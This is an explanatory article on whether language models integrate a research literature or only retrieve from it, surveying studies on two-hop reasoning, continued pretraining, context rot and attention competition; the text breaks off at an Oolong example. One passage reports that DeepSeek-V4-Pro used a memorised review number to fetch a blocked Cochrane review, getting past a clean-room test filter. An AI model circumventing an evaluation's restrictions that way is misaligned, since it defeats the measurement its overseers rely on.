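# Can language models integrate a whole research literature, or only retrieve from it?

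## What it means to integrate a research literature

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, including scientific papers, by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts each next word well. It can then answer questions, summarise documents and write reports. Scientists, doctors and students now use these models to find papers and learn what is in them. Help is useful because there is so much to read. The search engine that Adamidi, Chatzopoulos and Vergoulis (2026) used to survey this area in *Scientific Knowledge Discovery in the Age of Large Language Models* indexes more than 250 million publications.

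Few scientific questions can be answered from a single paper, so researchers write reviews, which gather the papers on a question and set out what they show together. In medicine the most formal kind is the systematic review, in which researchers find, screen and appraise every study on a question, following a protocol they set in advance. A systematic review from the organisation Cochrane may cover a few studies or hundreds, and its conclusion is about a paragraph long. Language models can easily write a paragraph that looks like this, but it is harder to tell whether they worked out the conclusion from the papers or found a sentence that somebody had already written.

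### Retrieval and integration

Suppose three research groups each publish a paper. The first group reports that a drug raises the level of a marker in the blood. The second shows that the marker protects against a disease. The third finds that the drug's effect on the marker disappears in people over 60.

Retrieval means finding a statement that a source already makes and restating it. A system can use retrieval to answer whether the drug raises the marker, because the drug study contains the answer. Integration means reaching a correct conclusion that depends on several sources and that none of them states. Deciding whether the drug should protect a 70-year-old from the disease requires integration. The drug study and the marker study together suggest that it should, but that reasoning does not hold for older patients, according to the age study, which never mentions the disease. The correct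 answer is that the papers give no reason to expect protection after 60, though the drug might still work in some other way that nobody has tested.

A system that finds only the drug study and the marker study will give a plausible but wrong answer, even though every citation checks out. If it finds all three studies and summarises them one after another, it will make no mistake, but it will only have retrieved them, because the reader still has to draw the conclusion.

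*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) states, "Retrieving papers is different from synthesising their contents"; a useful synthesis has to establish how each claim is supported and how the papers relate to one another. According to *From Papers to Mechanisms* (2026), search systems supply passages, but the model must still work out what role each piece of evidence plays and whether the pieces form a coherent mechanism. In the example, the model must recognise that the age study places a condition on the drug study's result.

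### Three routes into an answer

A language model can draw on a literature through its weights, the numbers set during training that store what the model absorbed from its training text. This route needs no search, and in principle the model can use everything it has absorbed at once. But the weights contain nothing from after a cutoff date, and they keep no reliable record of which paper a claim came from. Adamidi and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard to reproduce the reference lists of systematic reviews on a shoulder injury. The models queried no database, so the scores measured only how far the references they recalled overlapped with the real ones.

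The context window is the most text a model can take in at once, measured in tokens of about three quarters of an English word each. Putting papers into the window gives the model their exact wording, so it can quote them accurately. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) gave three AI tools all 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern behind severe storms in western Europe. Every quotation from OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, about a hundred from each, appeared word for word in the article. Google's NotebookLM altered 7 of its 101. But the window has a fixed size, and accuracy tends to fall as the text in it grows, an effect known as context rot.

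The remaining route is search. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection and then writes its answer from the passages it finds. OpenScholar, for example, searches 45 million open-access papers. A deep research agent searches and reads repeatedly before it writes a report. Search reaches recent papers and gives readers sources they can check, but the model cannot use a paper that the search misses. Al Kalbani and colleagues also asked five tools to find the Spanish-plume articles, and the best tool found 42 of the 102. It found 82 when the researchers signed it in to a university library, so paywalls and blocked websites caused many of the misses. A reader can't easily tell from an answer whether it draws on 42 articles or all 102.

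Most current products combine the routes. An agent searches, loads the results into its context window and interprets them using knowledge stored in its weights, so you can seldom tell from a correct answer alone which route produced it.

### How much text a literature holds

The size of a literature limits the routes open to it. Suppose that a paper runs to 10,000 tokens, or about 7,500 words.

| Body of papers | Papers | Tokens | Million-token windows needed |
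| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What one window holds | 100 | 1 million | 1 |
| A research field | 5,000 | 50 million | 50 |
| OpenScholar's store | 45 million | 450 billion | 450,000 |

The assumed length is somewhat high. Foppiano, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *SciLaD*, assembled 11 million English-language papers totaling 68.7 billion tokens, an average of about 6,000 each, excluding equations and the bodies of tables. At that length a window holds about 160 papers and a field needs 30 windows. The figure for OpenScholar's store is further off, because Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, cut their papers into 234 million passages of 250 words, or roughly 80 billion tokens. That is only about 1,300 words a paper, so many entries must hold far less than a full article.

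The corrections don't change the practical situation. The literature on a narrow topic such as the Spanish plume fits into about one context window, but a whole field's literature does not, so a system working on a field must choose what to read, read it in batches, or rely on its weights. Only training passes millions of papers through a model in full, and only the weights remain afterwards.

### Four tests of integration

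A fluent, well-cited paragraph may come from either retrieval or integration. Four tests help to separate them.

The answer must depend on several papers without appearing in any of them. In the example, a checker can go through the papers one at a time to see whether any of them would give the answer on its own. For a real question this takes a lot of work, because someone may have stated the conclusion in a paper, textbook or news report that the checker has never seen.

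The answer must also change correctly when someone adds, removes or alters a paper. Without the age study, the right conclusion would be that the drug probably protects a 70-year-old. If the age study put the threshold at 75, the conclusion would change for that patient but not for an 80-year-old. The order of the papers should make no difference. DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of test in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* on film reviews and medical evidence, with the models of the time, up to GPT-4. The summaries changed too much when the researchers reordered the inputs and too little when they changed the ratio of positive to negative inputs. Those models are now outdated, but the same test works on any system.

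Statisticians have long used a numerical version of the same test. A meta-analysis pools the results of several studies into one estimate, and a leave-one-out analysis recomputes that estimate with each study removed in turn. *AutoSynthesis* (2026), which presents an automated system for meta-analysis, includes such a check, in which the pooled effect stayed between about 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations whichever study was removed. This stability is reassuring when no single study should dominate, but it would be a fault in the drug example, where the conclusion depends on the age study.

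Retracted papers offer a natural experiment, because a sound synthesis should drop them. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 widely publicised retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted. The models answered from their weights alone, and their training data ran at least nine months past the last retraction. GPT-OSS 120B recognised 29 of the 161 retractions, Gemma 3 27B recognised 25 and DeepSeek R1 70B recognised 19. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example of the consequences, in which a small open model, OLMo 3 7B, confidently repeats a claim that has since been corrected in the scientific record.

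Access to search does not guarantee a better result. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) asked nine free AI tools five questions about each of 15 retracted articles in mid-2025. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for 8 of the 15 articles. Three products built for research did not get all five right for any article. The scoring was strict, since "heavily criticized" counted as a wrong description of a retracted article, and newer systems may do better. Still, a system that treats a retracted paper as valid cannot make the correction that this test requires.

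Integration also requires a system to notice when papers disagree and to weigh them by quality. Suppose a small, poorly controlled study finds that the drug does raise the marker after 60. Counting papers gives a tie with the age study, but a competent reviewer compares their size and design. The reviewer also checks whether the papers are independent. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns that several papers on one dataset or group of patients do not count as several pieces of evidence. In the Spanish-plume experiment, Al Kalbani and colleagues told their tools to call nothing a consensus unless the articles demonstrated it, but NotebookLM still wrote of "absolute consensus". One tool also described the plume as a warm, moist layer, repeating an error found in several of the articles. The 1968 paper that first described the plume has warm, dry air lying above a moist layer.

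Finally, the result must hold when the system cannot look up the finished synthesis. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on questions that Cochrane reviews had already answered. A system that finds the review has only "a simpler retrieval task", so they built a clean-room test that filters out Cochrane pages, anything that matches the review's title, and search results that appeared after the review. Scores fell for every system they tested. Blocking all access to a review is difficult. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had memorised a review's identifying number and used it to fetch the text from a medical database until the researchers closed the gap. A web filter also cannot remove a review from a model's weights, which is one reason the researchers add newly published reviews every month.

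### Recall, precision and F1

Researchers usually score such tests with three numbers. Recall is the share of what a system should find that it does find. Precision is the share of what it finds that is right. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a system can get a high F1 only if both are high.

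In the Spanish-plume study, experts judged that 18 of the 102 articles discuss the plume in substance and that 84 mention it only in passing. Codex labeled all 18 as substantial, for a recall of 1.00, but it gave the same label to 66 of the passing mentions. It was right about only 18 of the 84 articles it labeled substantial, so its precision was 0.21 and its F1 was 0.35. A rule that labeled every article substantial without reading any would have had an F1 of 0.30.

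Jung and colleagues apply the same idea to the facts in written conclusions. They break a system's text and the expert conclusion into single statements. Recall is the share of the experts' statements that the system's text covers. Precision is the share of the system's statements that the review supports, multiplied by one minus the share that it contradicts. If the review supports six of ten statements and contradicts two, precision is 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48. A contradicted statement therefore lowers precision more than one that the review does not address.

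### Two views of what models already do

Some researchers hold that training on a literature already integrates it. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, made the general argument in an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that a table of common phrases is enough to guess that "chips" follows "fish and", but that a system has to understand a question to predict its answer well. He also points out that the largest models have about a trillion connections and learn from trillions of examples, so training has to compress a great deal of knowledge into relatively few connections. Applied to a literature, the argument is that a network without room for every paper on the marker will do better by storing what the papers have in common. But compression may lose a qualification that appears in only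 one paper, like the age study's.

On the opposing view, models only find passages and combine them. François Chollet argues in the textbook *Deep Learning with Python* that a model's success on a problem depends on how familiar the problem is, not on how complex it is. Chollet's example is the trick question of whether a kilo of steel weighs more than a kilo of feathers. For some months after its release, ChatGPT would also answer that ten kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weighed the same. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, makes a related point in *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation with James Manyika (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). LeCun says that developers can train a model on the common questions, but that there is always a long tail of others, and that a "pure" language model does not search among possible answers. LeCun exempts systems that generate many candidate answers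 and select the best, which is now a common practice. Chollet's strong claim, that models fail on any sufficiently novel problem however simple, has not held up, because models have since solved problems that were new to everyone. But models may still do better on familiar questions, and the questions for which people most need a literature integrated are often those that nobody has yet answered in print.

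If a model saw the drug study and the marker study in separate training texts, Hinton's argument suggests that the link between them may already be in the weights. On the stitching view, the two findings stay unconnected until some text joins them. Thelwall's retraction result is compatible with the stitching view, because the models may have stored the news of a retraction in a form that they could not connect to the article's title and abstract.

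## Combining facts stored in a model's weights

A model trains on the drug study and the marker study separately. If it reads "the drug raises the level of" and gives the marker's name a low probability as the next word, training adjusts the weights slightly to make that name more likely. Perhaps billions of tokens later, the same thing happens with the marker study's sentence about the disease. The model can now complete either sentence. But neither adjustment depended on linking the drug to the disease, so an experiment is needed to find out whether the weights also contain that link.

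### A two-hop question, step by step

Researchers test whether models can combine stored facts by asking two-hop questions, which require joining two facts through an entity the question does not name. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, give the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" The unnamed entity, called the bridge, is John Lennon.

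If the model has to answer at once, without writing anything down first, it gets a single pass through its layers, which are stages of computation that run in a fixed order:

1. Early layers combine "performer" with "Imagine" and form an internal representation of John Lennon.
2. Later layers combine that representation with "spouse" and find Yoko Ono.
3. The last layers turn the result into the next token.

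Where the facts are stored in the network therefore matters. Suppose the fact linking "Imagine" to Lennon is in layer 20 and the fact about his marriage is in layer 10. By the time the model identifies Lennon, it has already passed the layer that could supply his spouse, and it cannot go back during the same pass. If training scattered facts evenly over the layers, about half of such pairs would be in a usable order, so a model limited only by this ordering should answer roughly half of these questions correctly.

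The models of 2024 did much worse on new facts. Balesni and colleagues, who first called their finding the "two-hop curse", invented 693 chains of two facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and trained four models on them, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. For 450 chains, the training text also included a question that required both facts, with its answer. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts. The models recalled the facts in those 243 chains perfectly but answered the questions that combined them at chance level. Forcing Llama to store the two facts in the right order of layers did not help.

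Other results from the same experiments led the team to soften the claim and drop the "curse" from the title. Models could combine two new facts when both appeared in the same training document or the same prompt. They could often combine a new fact with an old one. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could usually say who created Kevin's favourite language. Success also varied with the bridge between the two facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2025), Yang, Kassner and colleagues removed questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training text. On the remaining questions, models of that time got up to 80% right when the bridge was a country and about 5% when it was a year.

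### 100,000 invented people

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) controlled all of their models' training data. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a birthday, a birth city, a university, a subject, an employer, a city of work, one friend and one enemy. They split the people into two groups of 50,000 and chose each person's friend and enemy from that person's own group. This report calls the two groups the "joined group" and the "single-fact group".

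Each model was trained on biographies of all 100,000 people, in five paraphrases with the details in varying order, because earlier work had found that models cannot reliably recall a fact without such variation. A finding in a specialised paper seldom gets five paraphrases. Only the joined group also appeared in text that combined two facts. For example, if Marcus Halloway's friend is Delia Crane, and she was born in Ashford, the added text could leave out the bridge ("Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford") or name it ("Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford"). Either version could also be written as a triple, a bare record of person, relation and value. The team tried nine kinds of added text.

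They then fine-tuned each model (trained it further on a narrower task) on questions and answers about three quarters of the joined group. They tested the models on the remaining quarter and the whole single-fact group. The models had to answer in one pass, and random guessing would be right 1% to 2% of the time.

| Text added for the joined group | Two-hop questions, joined group | Two-hop questions, single-fact group | Single facts, single-fact group |
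| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1% | 1% | 97% |
| Single facts as triples | 1% | 1% | 97% |
| Sentences, bridge left out | 54% | 1% | 75% |
| Sentences, bridge named | 2% | 2% | 89% |
| Triples, bridge left out | 71% | 1% | 40% |
| Triples, bridge named | 2% | 2% | 37% |
| Triples, both versions | 69% | 1% | 48% |
| Sentences, both versions | 68% | 1% | 79% |
| Sentences and triples, both versions | 76% | 1% | 82% |
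| All of the above | 71% | 1% | 80% |

With no added text, a model that knew 97% of the single facts answered 1% of the two-hop questions correctly. The best mixture raised accuracy to 76% for the joined group but did not improve it for the single-fact group. The added text made the models forget some single facts, probably because it took up most of each training batch. Forgetting does not explain the single-fact group's failure, though, because even when a model answered both component questions correctly, it got essentially none of that group's joined questions right.

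The results in the rows where the added text names the bridge may seem odd, since that text contains the whole chain. This is probably because once "Delia Crane" appears, the model needs only her birthplace, which it already knows, to predict "Ashford". It has no need to get from Marcus to Ashford by itself. The same may apply to scientific prose, which nearly always names the bridge.

The 76% may also overstate how well the models join facts. The test questions did not appear in fine-tuning, but the joined sentences in the earlier training came from the whole joined group, so the models may have read some of the answers. Karmim and colleagues think the added text taught associations about particular people rather than a general method of joining facts. If so, much of the 76% is retrieval.

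These models were small, with 124 to 774 million weights, and the text was synthetic, with only two relations between people. The gap did not shrink with model size in that range, and it reappeared in a model built like Llama 3. The experiment leaves open whether ordinary long documents such as review articles, which often mention related facts a few pages apart, give a larger model the practice that the single-fact group never got.

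### Why the second lookup fails

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer model on symbolic facts and examined its internals. In terms of the Imagine question, the model answered reliably if the marriage had appeared in a training example that joined it to another fact, even if the song had never appeared in one. It always failed if the marriage had appeared only as a separate fact.

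By the fifth layer the model had found the bridge in either case, but the upper layers failed to use it. When a model learns "Lennon's spouse is Ono" as a single fact, its lower layers already produce Ono, so its upper layers learn only to pass her name to the output. They never learn to look up a spouse, which a two-hop question requires them to do. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by running the text through the same layers twice, so the layers that can look up a spouse run again after the model has found Lennon.

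Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, changed the training text but not the model. They repeated each single fact after a placeholder, which put it where it would appear at the end of a two-hop question. In a small world of 200 entities, the model could then answer questions that combined facts it had never seen together. It failed when they removed the examples of combined facts from the training text, or when they repeated only the tested facts in this way.

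Both repairs come from toy settings, and *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that they carry over. Controlled studies of two-hop questions usually train a model to predict only the answer, whereas a language model learns to predict every token. After "the mother of Ann's", the next token is a word such as "birthplace", so ordinary training pushes the model to predict that word at the point where it should be working out who the mother is. A standard model, a plain looped model and an improved looped design all stayed at or below 1.2% on the hard questions. Zhang and Chen then built a looped design that passes the bridge to the second loop as if it were a written word. Under answer-only training, two of its three variants answered almost everything correctly. Under ordinary training, the best variant peaked at 78% on average and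 then declined, ending anywhere between 14% and 86%, though it still recalled both facts.

Yao, Du and colleagues found in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) that small models can learn to answer questions of two, three or four hops in one pass, but that the training data they need grows exponentially with the number of hops.

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether models trained on real web text could combine facts. The models had up to 8 billion weights, and most were trained on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years and three statements like "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then asked for Bob's birth year. Most models scored close to 33%, the score expected from guessing among the three years. The 8-billion-weight models of the standard design reached about 50%, but lost most of their advantage over guessing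 when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. Because the prompt contained the facts, the test measured only the ability to combine them, not to store them. The models had not been fine-tuned, and Allen-Zhu expects that larger ones may learn the skill.

### What the largest models do

Larger models can combine facts stored in their weights without writing out intermediate steps. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested commercial models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. To answer, a model must recall that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions correctly in one pass. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, and the much older GPT-4 got 9.7% and 3.9%. For the two newer models, Greenblatt added the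 numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, which gave them more tokens to compute over but no more information. Without these numbers, Gemini's two-hop score fell to 46%. Gemini's hidden reasoning cannot be switched off by an ordinary setting, so there is a small chance that it used some on these questions.

By September 2026 the limit had moved again. Subramani wrote 24 puzzles and gave each one at least 20 times to two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, telling them to answer immediately. Neither used any reasoning tokens. In one family of puzzles, every version ended with the same three steps. The model had to identify a capital's airport, count the letters in the surname of the inventor it is named after, and name the element with that atomic number. The versions differed in how many steps came before these.

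| How the question identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Subramani calls the test unsystematic, but the slope and the gap between the models are both clear enough. One guess is that Astra is a looped model, which would fit Zhang and colleagues' results, though Raschka, writing the same month, still treated its architecture partly as rumour.

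So models can sometimes join stored facts by themselves, contrary to the strong form of the stitching view. But these facts are famous, and web text repeats them often and in many combinations. When Greenblatt kept only the better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, although Gemini 3 Pro's fell slightly. A result from one specialised paper is more like the facts in Karmim's single-fact group than a famous fact such as the age at which Tesla died.

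### Writing the steps out

A model that can write before answering doesn't have to combine the facts in a single pass. It can write "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon", which puts the bridge in the text. The remaining question requires only one fact, and the model gets a fresh pass through all its layers to answer it, so the order in which the facts are stored no longer matters. In the 2024 experiments, the models that failed completely at combining invented facts without writing anything out did well when they wrote the intermediate step. Today's reasoning models do this routinely. According to Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), most of the gains in capability between GPT-4 and the models just before Astra came from written reasoning rather than more computation within a single pass.

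For anyone who uses a model to read a literature, this solves most of the two-hop problem as the experiments pose it. But every question above includes the relations that connect the facts, such as "performer" and "spouse", so the model only has to follow them. A scientist who asks whether a drug protects against a disease names the drug and the disease but not the marker that links them. One who asks what else the drug might be good for names only the drug, and one who asks what the literature implies that nobody has noticed names neither the drug nor the disease.

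To illustrate how fast the work grows, suppose the model knows a million facts, each entity appears in 100 of them, and writing down and checking one pair of facts takes 20 tokens.

| What the question names | Pairs to check | Tokens to write |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drug and disease | 100 | 2,000 |
| Drug only | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Neither | 100 million | 2 billion |

A reasoning model can easily handle the first row and might manage the second, since a large laboratory could pay for two billion tokens. But nearly all of those 100 million pairs would be true and of no interest, and the model would have to pick out the few that matter. In practice, models don't work through such a list. They write down the connections that the question prompts, which probably favours those that people have often written about. Venuto and Venuto similarly argue that written reasoning helps models combine facts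 but does not remove the difficulty of searching a large space. They cite an earlier experiment on a complex comparison task in which small models drawing on their weights succeeded, while models using written reasoning struggled.

Exceptions are a separate problem. In the drug example, a model that combines the drug study with the marker study still gets the wrong answer for a 70-year-old. Because no step is missing from its reasoning, the model has no cue there to look for the age study. The patient's age is at least a hint. If the question were about patients in general, the model would have to think to ask whether the effect holds for everyone, and two-hop tests don't check whether it does so.

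### New papers and the knowledge cutoff

A model that reasons in writing can still combine only the facts in its weights, so it cannot recall a paper published after its knowledge cutoff, the date when its training text ends. Training a new model from scratch every month would cost too much, so researchers have tried to continue training existing models on newer text. The long-standing worry about this approach is catastrophic forgetting, in which the new material overwrites what the model knew.

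Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, continued pretraining six open models of 1 to 8 billion weights on educational web pages collected after each model's cutoff, then tested them with questions drawn from daily news. Five of the six improved on events after the cutoff. The average gain in F1 across all six was 0.04, and the largest was 0.09, for OLMo 2 7B. Scores on a set of general tests barely changed. Five models also improved slightly on events from before the cutoff, probably because many of the "new" pages were fresh copies of old ones. On true-or-false questions about recent events, OLMo 2 7B changed 25% of its answers from wrong to right and 13% from right to wrong. Training on 6 billion tokens of the best pages worked as well as training on 40 billion from a broader selection.

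The order of the training text can also matter. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) briefly trained Gemma 2 9B further on dated records about people, with the recent records in chronological order. The model's accuracy on questions about current facts rose from 42% to 98%, and it learned later changes in 1.8 times fewer steps than a copy trained on the same records in shuffled order. This is relevant to a literature in which later papers correct earlier ones, though a changing personal record is much simpler than a scientific dispute.

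Neither experiment used research papers. *ScienceMeter* (2025) used papers from ten fields, but gave the models only the abstracts. For each paper, GPT-4o wrote one claim that the paper supports and one that it refutes. The researchers compared five ways of updating two open models, some by further training and others by placing the new abstract in the prompt. In computer science, where they ran the full comparison, the best scores were 85.9% for keeping old claims, 71.7% for acquiring new ones, and 37.7% for anticipating claims from still later papers. No method was best on every measure. When the models had to write a claim themselves, they were confidently wrong about three times as often as they were unsure. Results also varied by field. With one training method, a model kept over 90% of the old claims in political science and 72% in materials science.

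Each of these claims can be checked against one paper, so even a perfect score for acquiring them would measure only retrieval. *PAPER2LLM++* (2026) describes a more ambitious use of new papers, limited to those about the failures of language models. The system checks whether the current model has the reported fault, turns the paper into training examples that address it, and tries to add them without undoing earlier repairs. This improves the model's behaviour, which is different from working out what several papers jointly imply.

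If the 2024 results on invented facts still hold, a model trained further on two new papers could often connect either one to something it had long known without writing out its reasoning, but it would have to write out its reasoning to connect the two new findings to each other. Alternatively, the model can read the papers when it needs them. In *ScienceMeter*, the larger model, OLMo 2 32B, kept 99% of its old claims when the new abstract was in its prompt, compared with 89% when it had been trained on the abstract. The smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, did better with training.

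## Reading many papers in one long context

A model with the papers in its context window can work from their exact wording, even if they were published after it was trained, and in principle it can compare any sentence with any other. But models use some parts of the text in a window much better than others.

### Lost in the middle and context rot

In *Lost in the Middle* (2024), Nelson Liu, Kevin Lin and colleagues gave language models a question and several documents, one of which contained the answer. The models did best when that document was near the start or end of the input, and worse when it was in the middle. People still repeat this as a rule for writing prompts, though the models tested are long out of date.

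Hong, Troynikov and Huber gave the wider problem its current name in *Context Rot* (2025), a report from Chroma, which makes search software for AI systems. They hid one sentence, such as a college classmate's best writing tip, in a long run of essays or research papers and asked 18 models about it. Accuracy fell as the text grew, and it fell faster when the question and the sentence had less wording in common. The position of the sentence made no notable difference in this test. Adding a similar but wrong sentence, such as a tip from a professor instead of a classmate, lowered accuracy further, and adding four lowered it more than adding one. The Claude models tended to reply that they could not find the answer, while the GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one.

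It is hard to tell from such results whether length itself harms performance, because a longer collection of essays about writing also contains more sentences that resemble a writing tip.

### How rival statements compete for attention

A model decides what to use through a calculation called attention. Before it produces each token, it gives every earlier token a score for how relevant that token looks. It then turns the scores into shares that add up to one:

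share of the evidence = exp(s) / (exp(s) + exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

Here s is the score of the evidence, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the scores of everything else in the window. The attention shares have a fixed total, so when one part of the window gains attention, other parts lose it. Suppose the evidence is a single token with a score of 12, neutral tokens score 0, and a rival statement also scores 12.

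| What surrounds the evidence | Evidence's share of attention |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 neutral tokens | 99% |
| 32,000 neutral tokens | 84% |
| 1,000 neutral tokens and one rival | 50% |
| 1,000 neutral tokens and five rivals | 17% |

A million tokens of neutral text would leave the evidence with 14% of the attention, but a single rival takes more attention from the evidence than 31,000 extra neutral tokens do.

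Yinuo Liu's *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) tested whether real models behave this way, using five small open models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights. Each text contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended with a request for the river's code. The rest was either neutral material (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or sentences of the same form, some of which gave the river a different code.

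Neutral filler barely reduced accuracy. Four of the five models stayed above 95% with up to 4,000 tokens of it, and Qwen2.5 1.5B, which Liu tested at greater lengths, stayed above 95% with up to 32,000. When sentences of the same form filled the same space, that model's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. Most of the drop came from rivals, sentences that gave the river another code, while sentences about the codes of other things did little harm. Liu measured loss as the logarithm of the factor by which the probability of the right answer falls. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the loss was 9 to 110 times as large when at least one rival was present, depending on the model. For Qwen2.5 1.5B at 2,048 tokens, one rival cut the probability of the right code to about a quarter, and six or more cut it to about a thirtieth.

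Liu also recorded the share of attention the models gave the evidence in each of 126,473 trials. This share explained 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, while text length explained 2% to 8%. Qwen2.5 1.5B lost almost nothing until the share fell to about 0.35, then failed abruptly.

These numbers probably overstate the models' weakness. Nothing in the text marks 4821 as the right code, so even a perfect reader who had to choose between two codes would be right only half the time. Qwen2.5 1.5B was right a quarter of the time, which is worse, but by less than the raw loss suggests. The study is also correlational, since Liu did not alter the attention directly to test whether it caused the loss, and it covers only small models on one artificial task.

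The best earlier evidence that length alone lowers accuracy came from Du and colleagues, who hid the added tokens from attention but kept their positions and still saw accuracy drop. Liu repeated the procedure on the river task. At 32,000 tokens, hidden filler lowered Qwen2.5 1.5B's accuracy by 46 points, while the same filler left visible didn't lower it at all. Hiding tokens leaves long gaps that never occur in training, so the procedure doesn't isolate length. Length can still do harm, since 4,096 tokens of blank space lowered the same model's score on a test of general knowledge from 59% to 36%.

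The result matters for a scientific literature because papers on one question are nearly all rivals in Liu's sense. A hundred trials of a drug use the same words for the same measurement and report different numbers. In the earlier example, later papers would probably repeat in their introductions that the drug raises the marker, while only the age study reports the exception. To answer a question about a 70-year-old, a model then has to pick out one sentence from dozens that closely resemble it. Liu recommends removing duplicates and resolving conflicts before the text reaches the model. That is good advice for a company's product manuals, but readers of a literature review need to know about the conflicts. Whether a model weighs those conflicts well is a separate question.

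### Larger models and longer texts

Bigger models lose accuracy with length too, though by very different amounts. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) uses software to generate sets of documents from a database, so that every question has a known answer. Among 26 open models tested with both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens of documents, the median model lost 10.4 percentage points of accuracy at the greater length. GLM 4.7 lost 3 points and Llama 3.3 70B lost 28. One very weak model improved slightly, probably because of noise.

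A model that did well at one context length could do much worse at the next. GLM 4.6 scored 93% at 32,000 tokens, 86% at 128,000 and 38% at 200,000, where it invented answers to 72% of the questions about things that the documents never mention. Scores fell most on questions that required several documents. Qwen3 Coder 480B still answered 82% of single-document questions correctly at 200,000 tokens, but its score on multi-document questions fell from 93% at 32,000 tokens to 61% at 200,000. Roig's software builds the documents from templates, so they closely resemble one another, which may add to the competition for attention.

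An agent that searches for its own material has another problem, because its window also fills with failed steps. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four large open models on hard search questions. The models often stopped long before filling their windows of 200,000 to 256,000 tokens. On one set of web questions, GLM-4.7 ended 58% of its attempts by giving up or by offering a wrong answer that it had marked as uncertain in its reasoning. It did this even on questions it solved in other attempts. Among attempts of similar length, those with more failed steps were more likely to end this way.

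Telling the model to keep searching lowered the 58% only to 57.8%. Clearing the window worked better. In one test, Qwen3.5 passed parts of the search to sub-agents, separate runs of a model that each get a fresh window, and saw only their summaries. Its accuracy on the same web questions rose from 35% to 54%. It also made more than twice as many searches and page visits, so part of the gain came from extra work.

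### One passage or every paper

Most tests of long context windows measure whether a model can find a hidden passage, and the best models now do this almost perfectly. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) argues that such tests are a poor guide to performance on harder tasks, because a task's difficulty depends on how the work grows with the length of the text. Three questions about 100 papers illustrate the difference.

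| Question | What the reader must use |
| --- | --- |
| What dose did the 2019 trial give? | 1 paper |
| How many of the trials found a benefit? | 100 papers |
| Which papers contradict each other? | 4,950 pairs of papers |

With 1,000 papers, answering the question about the dose still requires reading one paper, counting requires reading all 1,000, and searching for contradictions involves 499,500 pairs. A reader who misses 5% of the papers will usually still find the dose, but will almost certainly get the count wrong. Much of what reviewers do is more like counting or searching for contradictions.

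GPT-5 reliably found single hidden phrases in texts of every length that fit in its context window. But it scored 44% on a task that required using nearly every line of a 131,000-token text, and 0.1% on a task that required using nearly every pair of entries in a 32,000-token text.

### Counting with Oolong

The task that needs nearly every line is Oolong, a benchmark that Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025), in *Oolong*, designed so that each step is easy and only the accumulation is hard. One part of it uses short texts such as phone messages, headlines and reviews. A tiny version might contain these five messages:

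- You have won a cruise, reply YES to claim
- Running late, start without me
- Your parcel needs a fee, click here
- Did you feed the cat?
- Cheap loans, no questions asked

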